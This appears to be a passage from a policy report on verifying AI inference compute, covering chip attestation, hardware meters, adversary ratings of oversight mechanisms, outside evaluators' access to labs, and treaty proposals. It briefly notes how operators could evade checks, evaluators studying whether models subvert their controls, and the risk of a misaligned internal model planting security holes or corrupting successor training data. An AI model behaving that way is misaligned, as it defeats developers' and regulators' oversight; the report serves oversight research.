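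The UN board's brief lists the allocation of computing power between training and inference among the things that are possible to verify "today or in the near future". Its four routes are human audits, audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that audits require some access and trust. Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and suits an inference record well, because the employees who label jobs would know if the company told them to use the wrong label. The brief does not describe a test in which anyone verified such an allocation, so its claim is best read as a judgment that the components exist.

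### Statements signed by the chips

Hardware attestation would reduce the need to trust a company's logs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, computes a short fingerprint of what it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The regulator compares this fingerprint with that of the declared software or model. If they match and the key is secure, the chip loaded what the company declared. The company does not have to show the regulator the model's parameters or users' text.

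Attestation would fill in the record's model field with more certainty than an ordinary log. A signature on the model alone would not show how many tokens the chip then generated, or whether the user was a customer or an employee. The system could also sign a token count, but the regulator would then have to trust the counting software too. Chips that sign nothing would be missing from the results.

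Some of the technology for attested inference is already sold commercially. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support confidential computing, which isolates a job from the machine's owner and can attest to that isolation, and Google sells cloud machines with similar protection. But none of the four companies whose May 2026 documents Ansari examined offered attested inference through its ordinary customer interface. He rates attested inference as near-term, meaning two to three years of integration work, and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions.

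His hardware taxonomy rates attestation of AI workloads to a regulator's standard more cautiously, as still requiring research and development. It relies on earlier work which found that confidential computing did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. That limit applies even to the invented model, which needs at least two H100s. The two ratings are compatible, because a product that protects one cloud customer from another does not have to withstand an owner who physically possesses the chip.

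Two related methods are further from practical use. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model or the question. For leading models, the proof adds orders of magnitude more computation than a commercial service could handle. The other method, which exists only in research, attaches a certificate to each answer that binds together the input, model and machine.

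Counting operations inside the chip would give a regulator a figure that is independent of the company's accounts. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but their makers designed them to find faults, and software can reach them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest of three designs against a dishonest operator, though they might still suit a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies. The second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside world, but nobody has established how much this would slow the chip down. The third design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Its designer estimates that they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, but Ansari doubts that they would have enough room to protect themselves.

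Research that he cites estimates that developing such a meter would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have one. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed even more widely about hardware that could verify claims between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic considered it impossible. The brief recommends starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails in the meantime.

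### When the operator does not cooperate

All of these checks are easier when the company cooperates. Ansari tested the assumption of cooperation for 20 ways of governing inference, including monitoring, verification and direct controls such as usage limits. Commercial services already provide the technical basis for 15 of them. He then rated each one against four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the operator that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it) at three levels of capability.

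| Adversary | Adequate | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| User, low capability | 13 of 20 | 7 |
| User, medium capability | 6 of 20 | 14 |
| User, high capability | 3 of 20 | 17 |
| Operator, high capability | 0 of 20 | 3 partial, 17 inadequate |

The highly capable operator represents a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Most of the mechanisms measure, log or restrict activity through a company's platform, which such a state does not need. Attestation, signatures on an AI agent's actions and usage limits offer partial protection.

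The ratings against operators matter most for an inference record, because the operator files it. Across the three levels of operator capability, only 11 of the 60 ratings are "adequate". Seven of these are for controls on use, which are adequate only against the least capable operators, and three are for attestation or signatures. The only one for monitoring concerns customers' identities. Token accounting is therefore not rated adequate against operators at any level, so a regulator who relies on it needs other evidence that the operator has counted everything.

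These ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings against adversaries. Some of the adversary ratings also assume products that companies have not released. The broad result is still plausible because it follows from who controls the measuring equipment.

A domestic regulator would mostly face companies, which have more to lose from a false report than states do and fewer means of producing a convincing one. Ansari proposes a hardware standard that depends on the adversary. For companies and other private groups, cheating should cost more than complying. A state may be able to defeat the protection on its own chips, but the attempt should leave evidence that inspectors can later find, as in nuclear site inspections. Attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical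 even for a state, so he considers a weakness introduced during design or manufacture the more serious danger. A treaty under which countries declared their own use of AI chips would have to meet the harder standard, the one for states.

### Who would do the checking

A government would need people with access to the companies' internal systems, and some outsiders gained such access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It named compute and training information as examples of what it could not share publicly, and said it was instead giving evaluators deep access to its information. This suggests that the evaluators can see at least some data about computing, but the announcement does not commit Anthropic to showing them records of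 chip-hours or tokens broken down by use.

Their first published work gives a better idea of what they saw. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. An auditor of internal inference would need similar data, but METR was using them to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, not to check accounts.

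METR could not publish everything it had access to. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The same reason might well apply to a breakdown of computing by use. An auditor could still tell the public that the figures were correct without publishing them, and could give the figures to a regulator bound by confidentiality.

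Such access can lead reviewers to disagree with a company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but described it as plausible that the models had crossed a warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, describes the purpose as evaluating alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring systems. None of these requires an account of computing use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, one of the four evaluators, lists access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, and documents that argue for a model's safety. It does not list records of computing use. Transluce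 can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

Another of the four, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, including during internal use, which concerns how the models behave rather than how much they run. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both point out that this is less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

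Evaluators have also studied several companies at once, as a regulator would need to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed risks from the AI agents they use internally. A regulator could likewise ask every company the same questions about its chip-hours and tokens over the same weeks.

All of this access is voluntary, however, and METR and Transluce cannot compel a company to show them anything. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can demand records and punish banks for false ones. A government could give its own staff or approved auditors the power to demand records from AI companies. They would need accounting skills as well as knowledge of AI systems.

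METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people this might take. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If auditing each quarterly record took as much work, covering the 15 companies that the Commerce Department expected its 2024 rule to affect would require about 32 full-time auditors. Checking a sample of entries should take less time than a study of AI progress, but the first audits would probably take longer because companies would still be learning to label their jobs.

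## Whether anyone has proposed such a regime

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine how a company uses its computing power if the company lets them in. A law or treaty could require a regular record of that use, but no published proposal for a complete record was found. Six proposals from 2025 and 2026 each cover part of what such a record would include.

Two proposals concern work inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power among research, internal inference and customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should disclose about the models they use for their own research. Two more proposals respond to the finding that longer inference can make a model more capable without further training. *Governing AI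 Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) proposes counting inference toward the thresholds that decide which models the law covers. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes that providers declare how much reasoning a model may do in one call.

The remaining proposals are for agreements between countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted at MIRI, the institute that asked the Commerce Department for usage data in 2024. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how countries could check each other's declarations.

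The table tests all six against the specimen quarterly record.

| Proposal | Total inference | Internal use | Model | Who reports | Period | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of a company's compute | Yes, in operations | Yes, separately | No | AI company | Not fixed | Outsiders could corroborate |
| Disclosures on internal deployment | No, only a share | Yes | Its relation to public models | AI company | Average over one month | Details could go to auditors or regulators |
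| Threshold on all compute | Only above a threshold | Not separately | Needed to set the threshold | Cloud provider | When a user crosses the threshold | Regulator investigates |
| Inference budget declaration | No, only a limit per call | No | Yes | Model provider | Not fixed | Signed specifications and logs |
| Draft treaty | No, total chip use | Not separately | Not required | Countries | Chip register every 90 days | Inspectors, cameras, sensors |
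| Verification study | Could be calculated | Not separately | Yes | Owners and users of large clusters | Left open | Six independent layers |

Ansari reached a similar result in September 2026 after surveying laws and research papers on governing inference. He found a growing number of authors who saw the gap, but none who had specified the mechanisms for closing it. No complete scheme appears in his survey or among these six proposals, but one could exist in an unpublished government draft or a less widely read language.

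### Proposals about work inside AI companies

The closest match is the twelfth of the fourteen metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. A company would report how many computing operations it used for each of three stages of training, and for evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. The metric is meant to show how far AI systems are taking over AI research. If they are, internal inference should grow faster than customers' use, whereas both should rise if the company is merely growing.

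In the example quarter, internal inference took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and serving customers took 4.9 × 10²⁵, not counting attention and cached input. If both figures doubled in the next quarter, the company might simply have grown. If internal inference doubled while customer use stayed flat, AI copies would probably be doing more of the company's own work.

The metric does not require companies to report the model, tokens or chip-hours, so a switch to a smaller model would look like a fall in internal work. The paper acknowledges that efficiency gains can make the metric misleading in this way, and that demand from customers and investors also affects how a company divides its chips.

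Companies could also define the categories differently. The paper suggests automating the sorting, with one classifier to label jobs sent to a cluster and another to label chat and agent logs. The second would help with a weakness of the specimen, which relies on the company's own labels to separate coding from research. It would have to read what employees and agents were doing, so a company might prefer to run it internally and report only totals.

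The paper rates the metric as moderately to highly feasible because AI companies probably already track their computing closely to control costs and plan training runs. It recommends that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly with industry-wide totals, and names this metric as a good candidate for them. But it warns that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside organizations could corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves.

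If an agency adopted this metric, set a quarterly deadline and added model names, tokens and chip-hours, it would have most of the specimen record. It would still need the contract numbers that prevent two companies from reporting the same work.

Charnock and colleagues ask for more detail about what internal models do, including the kinds of task, how long models work without human steering, from seconds to days, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews. California, New York and the European Union already require reports but let developers decide what to measure, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their list partly for those reports. A state official could therefore use it without waiting for a new law.

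For the proposed question about the amount of inference, developers would report only the proportion of their internal inference that runs on "internally deployed models", averaged over the month before publication. They could measure inference in operations, chip-hours or tokens.

A proportion does not show the size of the total. If all of a company's internal inference ran on such models, it would report 100 percent whether it had 400 copies at work or 44,000. The proportion also depends on the unit. Suppose employees split their tokens equally between the invented model and one a fifth of its size, and only the larger model counts as internally deployed. The share would be 50 percent in tokens but 83 percent in operations.

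Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research or writing training data, and deliberately include models that customers can also use. But elsewhere they describe the proportion as a comparison between internally deployed models and public ones. The specimen developer uses the same model for its customers and researchers, so it could report 100 percent under the definition and zero under the description. Asking for total chip-hours on each model would avoid this inconsistency.

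### Proposals that respond to longer inference

Caputo proposes counting all the computation used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether the model falls under the rules for the most advanced models. Cloud providers would watch for inference that exceeded the model's training compute by some margin. Unless the user was trusted or had permission, the provider would report that inference, and a regulator could investigate.

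The effect depends on whether the provider counts each customer's inference separately or adds up the inference of all the developer's customers. The invented model's inference matches its training compute after 30 trillion tokens. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, a single customer would have to spend $300 million to use that many, so almost none would. But the specimen developer's customers together put about 2.25 trillion new input and output tokens a day through the model, so they would reach 30 trillion in about 13 days, and ordinary commercial success would trigger a report.

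Neither version would produce regular reports of use. A provider would have nothing to report about a model that stayed just below the limit, and an AI developer might count as a trusted user, which would exclude its internal inference. A provider that only rents out chips may not know which model is running, in which case it could not look up the model's training compute to compare with the inference.

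Caputo concedes that such monitoring is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because someone has to learn what the computation is for. It might also fail technically, if people can get dangerous results from a model without using an unusual amount of computation. He still thinks it may become necessary if risks rise sharply.

Caparelli Piochi starts from the same problem and offers a narrower remedy. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 even though it took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the European threshold. He proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call. An auditor could check the declaration using signed technical specifications and detailed logs.

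If the invented model's limit were 100,000 tokens per call, the declared figure would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, leaving out attention. That figure would be the same whether the model answered one call or a billion. An agent could also process many times the limit in total by making more calls. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent's task can involve hundreds of calls, and that total inference can far exceed training compute, but the declaration does not add up compute across calls.

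Caparelli Piochi also wants developers to test for dangerous abilities at the largest reasoning budget they allow, since a test with less reasoning may miss what the model can do once deployed. A regulator could check that the budget used in the test matched the declared one. Adding this figure to the European form would be sensible, because the form gives only the computation used for one sample task, which the provider chooses.

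### What the treaty proposals would have countries declare

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for other runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would mainly check that chips supposedly running those models were not training new ones.

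The draft would give inspectors an unusually complete list of chips. Each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility and give the treaty body a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speeds used earlier, they could run 160 copies of the hypothetical model for short chats. The American rule of 2024 would have required reports only for clusters of about 50,500 H100s or more, over 3,000 times as many. The treaty register would therefore include nearly all the small sites that an operator could use for inference without reporting them under the American rule.

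The register records only capacity, but the draft also requires continuous on-site checks of "total chip usage". It lists possible methods, such as inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power readings and devices on the chips. The options also include having operators declare their workloads and having inspectors rerun some of them to compare the results. The treaty body could choose these methods but would not have to, and the draft does not specify whether a declaration must include tokens or the model's name.

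The draft also allows the treaty body to slow the connections between chips so that they can run models but cannot easily train them. If a country set aside a group of chips in this way, the register would show roughly how much capacity it had reserved for inference. But these chips could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning, so some of their work might be part of training.

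Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and they expect controls on inference to be more invasive. As of August 2025, they also did not think existing models were capable enough for inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A year later, METR was measuring how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, so the draft's assumption about inference already needs to be reexamined.

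*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise recommends tracking chips, because its authors consider secret data centers hard to detect. Tracking works best while the relevant chips are expensive and few companies make them.

The study by Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, includes inference from the start. Under its proposal, organizations that own or use large amounts of computing power would confidentially declare what they own and how they use it. The declarations would cover the models, the training data, the code, the inputs and outputs of deployed models, and information such as how heavily the chips were used.

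The verifier would then try to answer four questions:

- Did the declared training, inference and other computing happen as described?
- Did the models, data and code follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do any other large-scale work?
- Are there any undeclared data centers or large, scattered collections of chips?

These questions fit an inference record well. The first would reveal whether a company had reported the wrong model, and the third whether it had left out some of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues also point out that checking public AI products would miss large non-public deployments, including unsafe research. Their framework therefore covers internal inference, though not as a separate category.

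A verifier could use the declared inputs and outputs to count every token in the specimen record, but the study does not propose publishing or even sending such totals. The data would go into protected hardware that releases only a small amount of information, such as whether the company complied. One of the study's example rules would require developers to disclose their most advanced models, the training compute and the test results, but not any figure for inference.

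A government could instead have the protected hardware report totals. The specimen's two tables contain only a few dozen numbers, so the hardware could release them without revealing the underlying text. Someone would still have to specify which accounts belonged to the company's staff, since the text alone might not show whether a programmer was an employee or a customer.

Checking inference by running it again is technically difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input, due to random choices and small rounding differences. The verifier must either control those differences or allow for them, and every allowance gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues outline ways to deal with this, but list storing sensitive data and detecting faked workloads among the other problems to solve.

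Their six layers of checking use security features in chips, network taps, sensors outside the chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could answer all four questions by itself. The question a layer answers worst limits its chance of catching a cheater. If a layer had a 90 percent chance of exposing false declarations but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, a cheater would build the data center, and the chance of detection would be about 30 percent.

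Baker and colleagues expect that an operator could get around the hardware layers until substantial research and development is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Countries that wanted only a positive account of how a company used its computing could skip some of the checks. Domestic regulators might start with this smaller set of checks, since companies have fewer ways to hide a data center than states do.

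The study covers only work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and it leaves the exact threshold to policymakers. If they set it at 2,000 chips for two months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, an operator could run nearly 20,000 copies of the invented model, all generating text continuously for those two months, without having to declare them.

### National totals, taxes and company accounts

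Governments and investors might obtain some of the same figures for other reasons. The value of China's national token total as a precedent depends on how officials obtain it. If companies report their counts, officials could ask them to also report the model and the purpose. If officials estimate the total from a survey or traffic, they would have to create a reporting system first. Either way, the published number does not show which models processed the tokens or how much of the work was internal.

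A tax on tokens would require more precise counting, because every counted token would cost someone money. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to tax cached input and hidden reasoning, and how to handle differences between tokenizers, since a flat tax per token could make one user pay five times as much as another for the same Tamil text.

A tax on sales would leave out internal inference, because nobody pays for it. In the specimen quarter, the developer's models generated 81 trillion tokens for customers and 17.3 trillion for its own staff, so the tax would have missed about 18 percent of the output. Taxing internal use as well would cover the rest, but it would give the developer a reason to describe internal inference as training.

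Company accounts are another starting point. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing was detailed enough for Downing to estimate the share of compute costs that went to serving customers. Investors have reason to keep asking for the cost of serving customers, because they need it to judge whether a company can make a profit. They have less reason to ask how many AI copies work for the company's researchers, and the cost of those copies is presumably counted with training under research and development. Dollar figures also change with chip prices, even when the amount of computing stays the same.

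### Total use as a guide to danger

Even if a government could get the whole specimen record, critics could object that total use is a weak indicator of danger. Frazier and Reddie write that a small system in a sensitive field may cause more harm than a large one confined to a research laboratory. They would keep computing power at most as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

The objection is correct about misuse. If a criminal needed a million tokens to plan a cyberattack, those tokens would be one part in 81 million of what the specimen developer's models generated for customers. A regulator could not detect them in a quarterly total.

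But internal inference takes place in the laboratory, which Frazier and Reddie use as the safer example. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model doing AI research there may have access to the software that trains its successors. If the model were misaligned, or if someone had tampered with it, it could put security holes into code, distort safety research or corrupt the next model's training data.

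The number of copies affects how well people can guard against this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. If each of the specimen developer's 44,000 copies made one code change a day and a person could review 50, the company would need 880 reviewers, compared with eight if it ran 400 copies. An official who knew the number of copies could ask whether the company's account of human review was believable.

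The case for reporting inference totals is weaker when the inference is done for customers. Those totals would help governments plan for electricity, track the economy and compare AI labor with human labor, but they would reveal little about whether any particular use was dangerous. A government worried only about misuse by outsiders would have little reason to collect them.

### Tests of capability and rules on particular uses

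Other critics would rather measure what a model can do. Ansari describes a framework by Pacchiardi and colleagues that would classify models by their performance in four areas of thinking instead of by computing power. Caparelli Piochi's tests at the maximum reasoning budget have a similar aim. Such tests address dangerous abilities directly, and a regulator can use the results before anyone has run the model at scale.

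A test of a model's ability doesn't show how widely a company uses that ability. Two companies with equally capable models would get the same score even if one had 400 copies doing research and the other had 44,000. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that test scores may not predict how much faster people work, because companies have to fit the models into their existing procedures. Most of its proposed metrics therefore track what companies do, including how researchers spend their time and which decisions they let AI make.

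Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability by February 2026. Charnock and colleagues, who want developers to publish scores on two benchmarks for research and programming, note that the most capable models may be near the top of these too. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the scores change little from one quarter to the next, while the amount of internal inference could still double.

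Rules on particular uses would not replace the record either, but they might make it more useful. For example, a rule could require a human expert to approve every change to the software that trains a company's most advanced models. An inspector enforcing it would want to know how many changes AI copies had made and how many people were available to check them. Chip-hours and tokens give only a rough idea of how many changes the copies made, so it would help to also ask Charnock and colleagues' question about the share of changes that people review.

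An agency that could adopt only one of these measures should probably begin with tests for dangerous abilities, because a very capable tool for attackers can do harm even when used on a small scale. If the agency was mainly worried about companies delegating their research to AI, it would learn more from a record of internal inference.

### Commercial secrets

AI companies would be reluctant to share the figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the division of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

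Charnock and colleagues raise a concern that goes beyond the companies' own interests. If a company publicly showed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same, and a safety rule meant to monitor the race could speed it up.

The best answer is to keep the detailed record from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish broad or adjusted figures and give the rest to regulators, or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. For example, a company could index its internal chip-hours to 100 in the first quarter. If they then rose from 21.6 million to 32.4 million, it would publish 150. This would hide the amount but reveal the growth, which is what might alarm competitors. Delaying publication, or publishing only an industry-wide total, would offer more protection.

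Confidential reporting still creates a risk, because a database covering every leading company would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. The harm from a leak would depend on what the database contains. Baker and colleagues distinguish information about data centers from a company's models and algorithms, whose theft would directly benefit a rival. The specimen record contains no model parameters, code or users' text, but it does reveal the company's strategy. That is a good reason to collect quarterly totals and leave the details with the company until an auditor needs them.

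### Open-weight models

A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot measure how people use it. Caparelli Piochi accepts this limit. His budget declaration applies when the provider controls the machines. For open-weight models, he would rely on model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with a model. A model card can describe the reasoning settings but cannot report how many people use them. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

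This is a serious problem for a record that developers keep, but less so for one that, like the specimen, comes from whoever runs the model. Large users would also have trouble hiding. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, but running a million copies of the invented model in groups of that size would take 6,250 separate groups and 100,000 chips. The treaty would also forbid splitting a larger cluster to avoid monitoring, and Baker and colleagues would treat scattered chips under one owner's control as a single cluster.

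Thousands of independent owners are harder to deal with, because they may all be following the rules. Scher and colleagues expect that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, even with the powers of a treaty. Smaller and more efficient models will also allow more work to move to ordinary computers, where no cloud provider keeps billing records. Baker and colleagues expect rising efficiency to make any fixed limit on AI capabilities impossible to enforce indefinitely, so they would use verification mainly to watch the newest and most capable systems. An inference record could also focus on those systems and include a figure for small-scale use, clearly marked as an estimate.
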